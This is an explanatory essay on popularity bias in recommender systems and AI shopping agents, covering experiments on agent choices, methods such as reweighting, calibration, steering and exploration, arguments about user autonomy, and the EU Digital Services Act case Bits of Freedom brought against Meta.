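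The agents favored products with more reviews, a sign of popularity. The researchers estimated that doubling a product's reviews would raise a 10% chance of selection to about 13% with Claude and 16% with GPT-4.1. If purchases lead to more reviews, agents could create a feedback loop that favors popular products, even when they learn nothing from one purchase to the next. The shop's own "Overall Pick" label had a bigger effect, raising the same 10% chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A platform could therefore influence agents much as it influences people.

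A model update can abruptly change which products a shopping agent favours. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the most frequently chosen lamp and toilet paper changed, although the products and prices were the same. One Fitbit watch's share of selections fell by about 25 percentage points. The preview version had also slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured those in the top row. If many shoppers relied on the same model, an update like this could shift a large part of a market at once.

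These models are old now, and the evidence on newer ones is more limited. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) had agents choose between pairs of products. They picked the first one listed in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, rather than the 50% expected if order didn't matter, and in about 65% when the products had little to distinguish them. However, this study also included older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports shopping experiments in which changes in prices, ratings and persuasive messages also shifted agents' choices substantially.

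*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a different task, in which they could choose between two products or decline. Without a customer's request, both always answered that they had too little information. With the real request, Claude chose the reference product in 44.7% of cases, compared with 13.3% when the researchers swapped in someone else's request. This is encouraging because the choice depended on what the customer wanted. But ACES told its models to use their best judgement, so these results don't show that newer models would spread their choices more widely under the ACES instructions.

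Agents may also make similar choices because they are built in similar ways. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), an overview of research on language models as consumers, points out that leading models learn from overlapping text and are trained in similar ways. It also notes that researchers still know little about how this affects whole markets.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which agents choose companies to carry their goods. The agents crowded onto a single carrier on the first day, before any carrier had built up a history. Showing each agent more carriers raised average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43, presumably because more agents could then find the same favourite. Limits on each carrier's capacity spread the excess demand to others within days. Films and songs have no such limit to push agents towards a second choice.

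### Whether agents widen the choice

Agents could still help less visible sellers by searching beyond the shop where a customer starts. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, report that Amazon's Shop Direct covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. A person could inspect only a tiny fraction of these.

Guo and colleagues model a market with three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A platform sells two of them, and without AI its customers never consider the third. With AI, all three are available. An assistant recommends the best two for each customer and lets her choose, while an agent picks the best one and asks her to approve the purchase. In the outcomes they analyse, the seller of the third product goes from no sales to making a profit in both cases.

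Customers don't necessarily gain from the extra option. In this model, people give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more. In an invented example, product A is worth $200 to a customer and costs $120. She compares it with C, buys A and is $80 better off. The platform then adds an assistant, and competition lowers A's price to $110. The assistant shows her A alongside B, which is worth $140 to her and costs $65. If B's lower price leads her to choose it, she is only $75 better off, $5 less than before the assistant was added.

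A is still the better choice, since it would leave her $90 better off and B only $75. But A costs 69% more than B and is worth only 43% more to her, so its high price stands out and she buys B. She ends up $5 worse off than before, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and her original choice became cheaper. An agent that chose for her would avoid this mistake. Even without one, other customers may gain enough from the assistant to outweigh such losses.

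Prices can also rise. When the platform sells A and B, the seller of B may keep its price high for customers who care about quality rather than cut it to attract those who might otherwise buy C. Guo and colleagues find that both the assistant and the agent can leave customers as a group better or worse off, depending on which products the platform sells and how sellers respond.

In the model, AI can find all three products and has exact information about what each customer wants. The agents in ACES were far less capable. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Even a better agent wouldn't necessarily spread sales across more products, because it could examine a million products for every customer and still send most customers to the same one.

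### The sources that AI search cites

AI search could also affect which websites get attention, because it writes an answer and cites a few sources instead of giving people a page of links. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* describes a study in which researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems tested four AI search systems, using more than 4,600 queries. The systems often cited less well-known websites than those in Google's ordinary results. Curry (2025), in *AI Search Engines Favor 'Less Popular' Websites Over Top Google Results*, adds that many of the cited sources weren't in Google's top 20 for the query.

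A University of Toronto study also found little overlap between the websites that language models cite and Google's top ten, according to Everything PR News' *Toronto Study* (2026). Across 1,000 queries that asked for rankings, the overlap averaged 4.0% for GPT-4o and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Low overlap doesn't prove that the cited sources were obscure, because a famous newspaper may rank 30th for a particular query.

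News seems to be different. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, finds that a small number of prominent news brands receive a very large share of the references in AI answers. These references are far more concentrated than visits to news sites were in 2017, whether people arrived through search, through social media or directly. The comparison is rough because it sets current AI citations against visits from nine years earlier.

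These findings can all be true. An AI system that always cites the same little-known website uses less popular sources than a search engine that sends people to ten famous ones, but its citations are more concentrated. News may also differ from other subjects because some publishers have commercial deals with AI companies, as Nielsen points out. AI tools send far fewer readers to news sites than older platforms do, so even a frequently cited publisher may gain little traffic.

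## Methods that spread attention, and what they cost

Music and video services typically pay creators based on how much people play their work, so creators who get less exposure tend to earn less. Schirmer and colleagues write that popularity bias reduces lesser-known creators' plays and revenue, makes their voices harder to hear, and encourages them to make whatever the algorithm seems to reward. Sellers in online shops have similar interests.

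Newcomers have the most to lose because the service has no data on them yet. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) describes how small random differences in early popularity grow over time on social media. Two creators whose work is equally good can therefore end up with very different incomes.

A recommender can also reproduce an inequality that it has no information about. Suppose women made 30% of the tracks on a service but have only 20% of the plays, because radio stations neglected them for years. If the service allocates exposure in proportion to past plays, women will again get 20% of it, even if listeners would like their tracks as much as men's. Schirmer and colleagues cite research on the under-representation of female artists as a real example of this.

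People may try to reduce popularity bias to spread exposure more evenly across items, to match each user's own taste for popular items, or to give new items a fair trial. These aims can conflict. If a listener plays only chart hits, matching her taste means recommending only hits, but spreading exposure means recommending fewer hits than she wants. Giving new items a fair trial means sometimes playing her an unknown track without knowing whether she will like it.

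### Reweighting the data

In the earlier example of two equally appealing films, dividing plays by the chance of being noticed corrected for the films' positions on the page. Reweighting builds the same correction into training:

corrected total error = sum over logged interactions of (model's error ÷ chance that the user was shown the item).

A play of a film that each user had a 50% chance of seeing counts as two plays, and a play of a film with a 1% chance counts as 100. This weighting is correct on average, because a play with a 1% chance of entering the log contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as if everyone had seen the film.

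In any one log, however, the result can be far off. Suppose 100 people would all play a certain documentary if they saw it, and each has a 1% chance of seeing it. The corrected number of plays should be 100. But there is a 37% chance that nobody sees it, which gives 0, and a 26% chance that two or more people do, which gives at least 200. If each person had a 50% chance of seeing it, the corrected number would be between 80 and 120 about 96% of the time. In general, the variance of one interaction's contribution is

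error² × (1 − p) ÷ p,

where p is the chance of being shown. The variance is 99 times as large at 1% as at 50%. An accidental click on a rarely shown film can therefore have a large effect on the model.

Engineers often limit this by capping the weights. With a cap of 20, the documentary's corrected plays would average 20 instead of 100, so the estimate would vary less, but the film would again look less popular than it is. Choosing some recommendations at random also helps, because the service then knows each item's chance of being recommended and doesn't have to estimate it.

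Reweighting does not favour niche items as such, so a hit will stay near the top if the people who happen to see it like it as much as its play count suggests. Schirmer and colleagues also describe training methods that counteract popularity more strongly, by sampling popular and unpopular items more evenly or by penalising a model whose scores follow popularity too closely. All these methods require the service to retrain its model.

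### Re-ranking the list

Re-ranking leaves the model alone and changes the order of its recommendations. One simple version divides each item's score by

1 + α × (item's popularity ÷ popularity of the biggest hit).

With α = 1, the popularity penalty halves the biggest hit's score and barely changes an obscure title's. The penalty can spread exposure, but because it is the same for every user, it also lowers hits in the rankings of users who want them.

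Calibration instead tries to match the mix in each user's history. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace the term to a 2018 paper by Harald Steck, who argued that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get recommendations in about the same proportions. Other researchers have applied the idea to popular and niche items. A program looks for the list with the highest value of

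(1 − λ) × total predicted relevance − λ × distance between the history's mix and the list's mix,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the match matters.

Suppose niche titles make up 70% of a viewer's history, and the model estimates her chance of enjoying each available title. The best hits score 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76. The best niche titles score 0.85, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.50. Sorting by score alone gives her a ten-title list with eight hits and two niche titles.

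For simplicity, the distance here is the gap between 70% and the list's niche share. Replacing the weakest hit (0.76) with the next niche title (0.74) lowers relevance by 0.02 and narrows the gap by 0.1. The next four swaps would lower relevance by 0.08, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.34. With λ = 0.5, a swap is worthwhile if it lowers relevance by less than 0.1, so the program makes only the first two.

| λ | Niche titles in the list of ten | Total relevance |
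|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.28 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8.18 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 7.84 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 7.50 |

Total relevance here is the number of titles she can expect to enjoy. Matching her history perfectly reduces that number by 0.78, and nearly half of the reduction comes from the last swap. These losses are the model's estimates, however. If its estimates for the five added titles are each 0.16 too low, perhaps because it has little data on them, she loses nothing.

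Many calibration methods measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up

share in the history × ln(share in the history ÷ share in the list)

over the categories. It is 0.58 for the original list and only 0.02 for the list with six niche titles. This measure penalises large mismatches heavily and small ones hardly at all, so a program that uses it has little reason to make the expensive last swap.

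There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten titles from 100 candidates. Programs can avoid checking them all by building the list one title at a time, always adding the title that improves the total most. The candidates are usually the original model's top 100, according to Corrêa da Silva and Jannach. If only four of those are niche, no value of λ can put seven niche titles on the list.

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach also point out that old preferences may no longer matter and that the line between "popular" and "niche" is hard to draw. Calibration can even make recommendations less varied for someone with a narrow history. If most users have watched mainly hits, calibration may do little to spread exposure.

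### Steering the model for each user

Schirmer and colleagues' method, SPREE, adjusts a sequence model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, while the model is producing recommendations. They created 5,000 artificial users who had consumed only items from the most popular 10% and another 5,000 who had consumed only items from the least popular 10%. They then ran both groups through the model and recorded its activations. Subtracting the first group's average from the second's gave them a direction that leads towards less popular recommendations.

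SPREE then has to determine how far to move each user, and which way. It uses

bias = share of the user's history that is no more popular than the median recommendation − 0.5.

If the share is 70%, the bias is +0.2 and the recommendations are too popular for this user. If it is 40%, the bias is −0.1 and they are not popular enough. A small additional model estimates the bias from the activations, and SPREE calculates

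new activations = old activations + strength × estimated bias × direction.

This moves the first user towards niche items and the second user half as far towards hits.

In tests on four datasets, SPREE reduced the popularity calibration error by 4% for places people visited in Tokyo, 9% for beer ratings, and 16% and 9% for a smaller and a larger set of MovieLens ratings. These improvements are modest, and when Schirmer and colleagues chose the steering strength for this comparison, they accepted a loss of up to 10% on their accuracy measure. The loss was often much smaller, and accuracy could rise slightly on the beer data.

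Steering everyone equally towards less popular items raised the error by 143% on the Tokyo data and 106% on the smaller MovieLens set, but on the larger MovieLens set it worked about as well as SPREE. The original model already matched users' histories well in Tokyo, and on the other three datasets its recommendations were, if anything, slightly less popular than those histories. A service that assumes it recommends too many hits could therefore make its recommendations worse.

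SPREE left the average popularity of recommendations almost unchanged, because it showed some users more of the popular items and others fewer. Schirmer and colleagues hope that serving users' tastes better will also help small creators, but this result gives little reason to expect large gains for those creators as a group. The method also corrects only for the median, so it can't separately add the very obscure and very popular items that one person might want. All the tests used old logs, and none of the logs came from a music service.

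### Giving new items a trial

Changing the order of recommendations reveals nothing about an item that nobody has tried. Exploration means showing people items they may not like in order to find out. One standard method adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated appeal + bonus × uncertainty.

Suppose a hit has an estimated appeal of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and a new video has an estimate of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.15. If the system adds each item's uncertainty to its estimate as a bonus, the new video scores 0.65 and ranks above the hit, which scores 0.61. As more people see the video, its uncertainty shrinks, and it keeps its place only if they like it. Another method, Thompson sampling, draws a random plausible value for each item and recommends the item with the highest draw, so uncertain items sometimes win.

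A service can also reserve some slots for items that few people have seen. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested this on one of the largest short-video platforms. The normal system filled every slot for the control group. For the treatment group, it left some slots for new and little-seen videos that resembled what the user had watched before. Once a video had collected enough positive responses, it was no longer eligible for the reserved slots and competed with all other videos for the rest.

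The experiment split both users and videos between the treatment and control groups. Otherwise, a video that caught on in the treatment group would soon have reached the control group, hiding the treatment's benefit.

In the treatment group, 119% more videos received over 100 positive responses within a week of leaving the reserved slots. Over three months, the numbers of videos that passed 10,000, one million and 10 million responses were each about 50% higher. Because the increase was similar at these three levels, exploration may change which videos become popular without making attention much more equal. Creators in the treatment group also later made more videos that attracted an audience.

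Exploration gives users some weaker recommendations, but the loss of engagement can be small. *Online Matching* (2023) reports an experiment with a pool of roughly ten million recent videos, in which exploration reduced overall engagement by 0.05%. For someone who watches for an hour and a half a day, that would be about three seconds less. In a month-long experiment in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), a dedicated slot for new content increased the time people spent on small providers' work by 5.5%. Providers uploaded more, and users' short-term engagement fell only slightly.

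These drawbacks are short-term, and Su and colleagues argue that users gain in the long run from having more good videos to discover. They tested this by removing part of the catalogue for some users for four weeks and counting how many satisfied people used the service each day. A model used survey data to predict who was satisfied, so the count is better evidence than watch time alone but still indirect.

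Jaoua and colleagues want trials to be fair between creators as well as useful to the platform. If viewers follow a creator only when she is better than everyone they already follow, a decent creator gains a follower from someone who sees her first but not from someone who has already found a better one. To balance the order, they show each possible ordered pair of creators to an equal number of viewers. With three creators and one viewer per pair, this takes six viewers, and the best creator gets four followers, the second three and the third two.

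In simulations with the ordered pairs, each creator ended up at least as high in the follower ranking as her quality warranted in 80% or more of the runs. Without the pairs, the figure for the least fortunate creator was below 60%. But the model assumes that everyone agrees about quality, and the number of pairs to show grows quickly, reaching about a trillion on a platform with a million creators. The method also helped less when the simulated platforms started with a strong bias.

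### What happened when platforms shifted exposure

In *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, Chen, Chan and colleagues (2024) report a large experiment on a music-streaming service. They randomly assigned users to get video recommendations from either the normal algorithm or a version designed to recommend more varied content. On average, users who got the more varied recommendations did not watch a more varied mix, and they clicked on videos on slightly fewer days.

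Among active users, by contrast, a 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations led to a 0.55% increase in the diversity of what they consumed, and they consumed as much as before. The system also predicted their preferences more accurately, which may explain why its varied suggestions suited them. Active users account for most of the activity on the service, so Chen and colleagues suggest diversifying recommendations for them in particular. The experiment tested more varied recommendations rather than less popular ones, and a varied list can still consist entirely of popular items.

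*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment on a very large video-sharing platform in January 2021. The platform classed about 0.3% of its creators as highly popular. For eight days, it stopped recommending a random 15% of these creators to the treatment group. Users in this group watched for 1.34% less time but uploaded 2.71% more videos.

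The blocked stars lost exposure and viewers missed some videos they would have watched, while other creators took the stars' places. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing fewer stars makes people feel they face less competition. People who watch less also have more time to make videos. The extra uploads benefit the platform only if people want to watch them, and the experiment was too short to settle whether they do. During the experiment, the treatment group's videos were no less engaging than before.

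Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, describe a platform in Asia that did nearly the reverse in December 2022. For 4.5 million viewers, it removed half the videos by small creators (those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of all creators on the platform) from the pool of possible recommendations. Those viewers' watch time rose by 0.33% compared with a control group of 9 million.

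Hu and colleagues emphasise that active viewers watched less after the change, while everyone else watched more. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the published figures imply that active viewers' watch time fell by only about 0.1%. That is around 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that less active viewers prefer established creators than that active viewers need small ones.

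Viewers finished about 16% of the small creators' videos they started, compared with 36% for other creators. This could be because the videos were of lower quality, or because the system has less data on small creators and may show their videos to the wrong people.

Earlier in 2022, the same platform gave about 480,000 small creators extra weight in its rankings for two weeks. Their exposure rose to nearly four times that of a control group. They uploaded 5.87% more videos and gained almost four times as many new followers, with no detectable fall in likes or comments per view. Other creators must have lost some exposure, because viewers' time is limited. Boosting every small creator at once would therefore do less for each of them.

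The benefits were also uneven. Fewer than 1% of these small creators were relatively popular before the experiment, but the results imply that they received about a third of the additional followers. They also added about seven times as many extra videos each as the rest, though this was a smaller percentage increase because they were already uploading far more. Attention can remain highly concentrated among small creators even when the group gets more of it.

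### What users notice

Watch time doesn't fully measure whether people like these changes, so it helps to ask them. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a study by Ungruh and colleagues in which reducing popularity bias had no significant effect on users' satisfaction. They also describe a live test in which calibrated recommendations did not reduce clicks. Both results are reassuring, but neither shows that people valued the change, and a study with too few participants can miss a real effect.

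People may like variety more when they choose it themselves. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) combined a field experiment with interviews and a survey. Broader recommendations, offered through interactive controls, increased engagement and satisfaction and helped people explore beyond their usual films. These effects may be partly due to the controls, because people could explore when they were in the mood.

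More recent field experiments had similar results, though they tested somewhat different things. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment with over 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat. People tended to favour familiar content, but algorithmic recommendations increased their engagement with novel content. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky in the weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. A feed that diversified how extreme the posts were showed people less contentious content than an engagement-based feed and still gave them a positive experience. Neither result shows whether people would notice or welcome a shift away from popular items, and the evidence on that question remains the weakest.

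### Whether spreading attention makes recommendations worse

One objection to all these methods is that they show people things they don't want, and the experiments partly support it. Users watched less when the platform blocked some of its stars, and slightly more when it removed small creators' videos. A method that regularly replaces people's favourites with videos by creators they don't know is unlikely to please them.

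Better prediction can spread attention without making recommendations worse. Suppose a model gives each of 100 niche films a score of 0.5 for a viewer because it can't distinguish the ones that suit her from the rest. She actually has a 90% chance of enjoying each film in one half and a 10% chance of enjoying each film in the other. Replacing hits that score 0.8 with films picked from these 100 would make her list worse. But a model that could distinguish the two halves would recommend the better half ahead of the hits, without any penalty on popularity.

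Netflix's updates spread viewing slightly in roughly this way, without any rule favouring less popular titles. The active users in Chen and colleagues' study also fit the argument, since their preferences were easier to predict and they accepted more variety. The blocked-stars experiment is a weak test of the argument, because the platform removed stars at random, whether or not a user loved them, and its predictions did not improve.

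Better prediction is therefore the more attractive method when a service has enough data. But it can't help a new item that has no data, so the service has to show that item to some users first. Exploration works well with better prediction because a few weaker recommendations now provide the data for better ones later. Re-ranking makes more sense for a service that wants to help small creators for their own sake and will accept some loss of relevance.

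### Why very rare items stay hard to match

No method can do much for an item with hardly any data unless the service can collect more. Luminate counted 253 million tracks. If a music service played each of them to 1,000 listeners, for example, this would take 253 billion plays, or about 5% of all streams in 2025. Doing this only for the tracks added that year would take about 0.7%, which is more realistic.

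Even playing a track to 1,000 listeners may not reach anyone who would love it. If one listener in 10,000 would love the track, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 would. The service can improve the odds by using the track's sound, genre or description to choose the listeners. If the service finds a group in which one person in 100 would love the track, playing it to 200 of them gives an 87% chance of reaching at least one who would.

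One enthusiastic listener gives the service very little evidence about who else would like a track. The service has to work out what this listener has in common with the track's other potential fans, none of whom have heard it. Exploration therefore helps most with new items that a fair number of people would like.

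## Recommendation and user autonomy

A service can change how widely it spreads users' attention without telling them, and most of the methods in the last section work this way. Even if the recommendations suit people, those who follow them may not be making their own choices.

A person chooses autonomously when she has real alternatives and acts on reasons and preferences she would endorse on reflection. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) describes the theories behind this definition. Some philosophers hold that people are autonomous when they act on motives they recognise as their own. Others think people must also respond to good reasons and be able to change course when those reasons change. An addict who embraces his craving is autonomous on the first view but not on the second, because he ignores what the craving is doing to him. Other philosophers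 emphasise opportunities, because good judgement is of little use without options to choose between.

None of these theories requires freedom from outside influence, which nobody would have even without recommender systems. People get their tastes from parents, friends, schools and advertising, and Bonicalzi and colleagues cite decades of psychology showing that even trivial features of a situation can affect what people do.

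Being autonomous is different from having a right to be treated as autonomous. If a website tries to trick a shopper and she sees through it, her choice is still her own, but the website has treated her badly by trying. A regulator can therefore object to a manipulative design without proving that it fooled anyone.

### Do recommendations narrow people's choices?

One argument that recommendation reduces autonomy goes like this:

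1. People can choose only from the options they know about.
2. In a large catalogue, the recommender largely determines which options those are.
3. People are less autonomous when someone else has narrowed their options in this way.

The first two claims are mostly true, although people also search by name and hear about things from friends. The third is much weaker, because every way of presenting a catalogue narrows it. A shop window shows a few products, and a chart lists only the bestsellers. Someone who looks at 20 of 7,000 films before giving up sees about 0.3% of the catalogue, however the films are ordered.

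A recommender can even give the viewer more real alternatives. In the earlier example, 2% of the catalogue and 20% of the recommended list would suit her, so if she looks at 20 titles, she can expect to find 0.4 suitable ones in the catalogue and four on the list. Longer lists don't necessarily help. Guo and colleagues cite a field experiment in which larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search.

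Filtering also saves attention for decisions that matter more. The viewer in that example saved over 20 minutes an evening, which she could spend on choosing a school or a pension. Bonicalzi and colleagues make a similar point about expertise, arguing that relying on a trustworthy source is often a good way of responding to reasons because nobody can check everything personally. But a feed that saves someone 20 minutes of searching and then keeps her watching two hours longer than she intended takes more attention than it saves.

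A shop window shows everyone the same display, so passers-by can compare what they saw, and a journalist can report that the shop has hidden the cheap kettles. This is harder with a personalised page, which only one person sees. The page can also adapt to that person's weaknesses, such as a habit of clicking on alarming headlines late at night. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that on TikTok, videos start playing before the user has chosen anything.

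Narrowing probably matters most for news and politics. Bonicalzi and colleagues worry that people who mostly see similar content will get less practice at questioning their own views. They cite a large 2015 study of Facebook in which posts that matched people's politics far outnumbered posts that challenged them. Much of that difference, though, could be due to people's choice of friends rather than the recommender.

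Popularity bias weakens the defence of filtering, which depends on recommendations suiting the person who gets them. If a jazz listener gets a page of chart hits because the system has too little data on jazz, the system has narrowed her options and given her little in return.

### Do recommendations create the tastes they serve?

A second argument concerns how people come to want what they want:

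1. Recommendations affect what people watch, read and buy.
2. What people watch, read and buy affects their later tastes.
3. The service treats their later choices as evidence of what they want.
4. Satisfying those tastes therefore doesn't show that the service is giving people what they would have wanted without it.

In an invented example, a listener likes jazz and folk equally, at 6 out of 10. Each track she hears raises her liking for its genre by 0.1. If the service happens to play her 20 jazz tracks, she will like jazz at 8 and folk at 6, and the service will correctly predict that she prefers jazz. If it had played 20 folk tracks instead, it would have correctly predicted that she prefers folk, so an accurate prediction isn't evidence that the service discovered her taste rather than created it.

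Milano, Taddeo and Floridi argue in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that a recommender helps to construct a user's identity, partly from the behaviour of other users, rather than simply tracking a fixed one. Its categories may also mean nothing to the person they describe, who can accept or reject the label "jazz fan" but can hardly dispute a list of numbers. Bonicalzi and colleagues suggest that people may come to see themselves as, for example, keen followers of a type of news that wasn't especially important to them before.

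Teachers, friends and radio stations shape tastes, as recommenders do. If a listener is glad to have discovered jazz through a recommender, it seems odd to say that the preference isn't hers. Klimashevskaia, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Recommender Systems*, cites research on the construction of preferences, according to which people often form a preference while choosing rather than consult one they already had. For many small choices, then, there may be no original preference for a recommender to distort. People also misjudge their own tastes, and Bonicalzi and colleagues allow that a recommender might sometimes give them a more accurate picture of what they like.

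This reply works well for jazz, but it is less convincing when recommendations also change the standards by which people judge them. Someone whose feed has gradually convinced him that all other news sources are lying may endorse the feed enthusiastically. A better test is whether he would still endorse it if he understood how he came to trust it and had spent some time with the alternatives.

The evidence for the first claim is strong, since the live experiments show that recommendations change what people consume. The claim about later tastes is harder to test, because people's behaviour may change even if their tastes don't. In the MovieLens experiment, recommending a film that people were very unsure about moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. This changed what they believed about the film, as reading a review might, but their taste in films may have stayed the same.

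Researchers can test whether recommendations change people's tastes by randomly giving groups different recommendations, then removing that difference and checking whether the groups still choose differently. The Spotify experiment came close to this, and the differences between its groups faded quickly once it ended. This is evidence against a large, lasting change in taste, though two weeks of podcast recommendations is much less exposure than years of a social media feed.

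Logs can also make it look as if tastes have changed when they haven't, as they did for the simulated women in Mansoury and colleagues' study. A company that looked only at its own log could easily mistake a lack of alternatives for a change in taste.

### Whose aims does the recommender serve?

The third argument is the strongest:

1. A company chooses what its recommender optimises, such as sales, viewing time or subscriptions.
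2. These aims sometimes conflict with what users want.
3. Users can't see the aims or change them.
4. People who follow the recommendations may therefore serve the company's aims without knowing it.

Suppose a shop's system estimates that a customer has an 80% chance of being happy with one kettle and a 75% chance with another. The shop makes $2 on the first and $6 on the second. If it ranks products by

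score = chance of being happy + 0.02 × profit in dollars,

the first kettle scores 0.84 and the second 0.87. The customer sees the second kettle first under the heading "recommended for you". She might not mind if she knew the formula, since the difference is small and the shop has to make money, but she has had no chance to decide.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. They add that companies know far more than their users, which makes such designs easier to create. Milano and colleagues discuss the anthropologist Nick Seaver's comparison of recommenders to traps. A good trap works because its maker understands what the animal wants. Similarly, a feed can keep people watching by using their own motives, without forcing them. Milano and colleagues conclude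 that because people can hardly avoid these traps, they should ask how to make the traps work for them.

People can benefit from recommendations even when the recommender's aims conflict with their own. Morozov and colleagues estimated that shoppers gained from personalised rankings that gave some weight to the retailer's profits. But a person can benefit from a decision she had no part in, so this result is a better reply to objections about welfare than to objections about autonomy.

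People often delegate choices without losing their autonomy. A customer who asks a bookseller for a good thriller doesn't inspect the bookseller's reasoning, and knows that the bookseller wants to sell books. The choice is still hers if she understands roughly what the bookseller is trying to do, is content with that, and can go elsewhere if the books disappoint her.

A recommender can meet the same conditions, but many make this difficult. Users need some explanation of what the system is designed to achieve, but Milano and colleagues note that accurate explanations can be too complex to compute or understand. Users also need a way to stop using the recommender without giving up too much. Someone whose friends all use one social network would sacrifice a lot by leaving it to escape its algorithm. A switch inside the app would let her give up much less, provided that it works and that the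 feed she gets instead is usable.

Milano and colleagues warn that even good user controls can shift responsibility from companies to people who don't have the time or knowledge to manage them. People who understand the settings would then be better protected than everyone else.

### When an agent makes the purchase

A recommender that lists ten kettles leaves the final comparison to the customer, while an AI agent that picks one makes the comparison for her. In the model by Guo and colleagues, this is the main difference between an assistant and an agent, because the customer must approve the purchase in both cases.

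A user who must approve an agent's purchases can reject one that would make her worse off, but she can't discover a better option this way if the agent never mentions it. Suppose the agent proposes a kettle that costs $30 and is worth $40 to her. She approves, because she will be $10 better off. If another kettle at the same price was worth $48 to her, she has missed out on a further $8 and has no way of knowing. She might have seen both kettles if the agent had given her a list.

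An agent can still be the better choice for some people because, in Guo and colleagues' model, it avoids the mistakes customers make when comparing products. But that model assumes a perfectly loyal agent, and real agents may not be loyal. In the ACES experiments, a product's position and the shop's own label could sway them. Guo and colleagues also mention that retailers already edit their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations. A shopper is less likely to notice a shop steering her agent than steering her directly.

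The company that provides an agent may also have its own reasons to encourage delegation. In the outcomes Guo and colleagues analyse, the platform earns at least as much when an agent chooses as when an assistant recommends, but the design it prefers can leave customers as a group worse off than they would be without AI. Heavy promotion of an agent is therefore not good evidence that customers are better off with it.

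How much this matters depends on the purchase. Most people would happily let an agent reorder their usual toothpaste, and they can switch brands next month. For a sofa, the agent could also show the runner-up and explain its choice in a sentence. The customer could then judge the choice in a minute or two, much less time than she would spend searching herself.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

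Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria that determine what they recommend and how users can change them. If a platform offers several versions of its recommender, it must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from where the recommendations appear.

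Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or make it hard for them to choose freely.

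These articles roughly match the conditions for autonomous delegation, since users get an explanation and a way to opt out. But a platform may leave profiling on by default, and Article 38 doesn't specify how the alternative should work. The rules also cover only platforms that publish material from their users or from other sellers, such as social networks and marketplaces. They generally don't cover services that stream a catalogue they have licensed themselves, such as Netflix.

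The articles are also vague about design. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the European Commission, the main enforcer for the largest platforms, had not officially interpreted the rule on switching. A Dutch court therefore had to decide what counts as an easy switch.

### The Dutch case against Meta

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Both apps offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it. The apps also went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section, so users had to make the same choice again each time.

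On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had violated the Digital Services Act by failing to preserve people's choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* quotes the court as holding that the law exists so that people have "genuine autonomy" and a real say in what platforms show them. According to Fabbri, the judges also thought that having to choose repeatedly would lead to "choice fatigue". The court ordered Meta to remember people's choices and make the option easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

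Meta had said the changes would take six to twelve months. The court of appeal gave the company until the end of December, and Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. In this appeal, Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the law. It still disagreed with the finding and planned to contest it in full proceedings, since this urgent case led only to a provisional order.

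The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that many people wouldn't realise that the small arrow next to "For You" on Instagram opened a menu with other feeds, because such arrows are a common sign for a menu. Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the feed without profiling lost useful functions, but the court didn't rule on this because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a claim to it. This leaves an important question open, because a feed that is much worse for reasons unrelated to profiling is hardly a real alternative.

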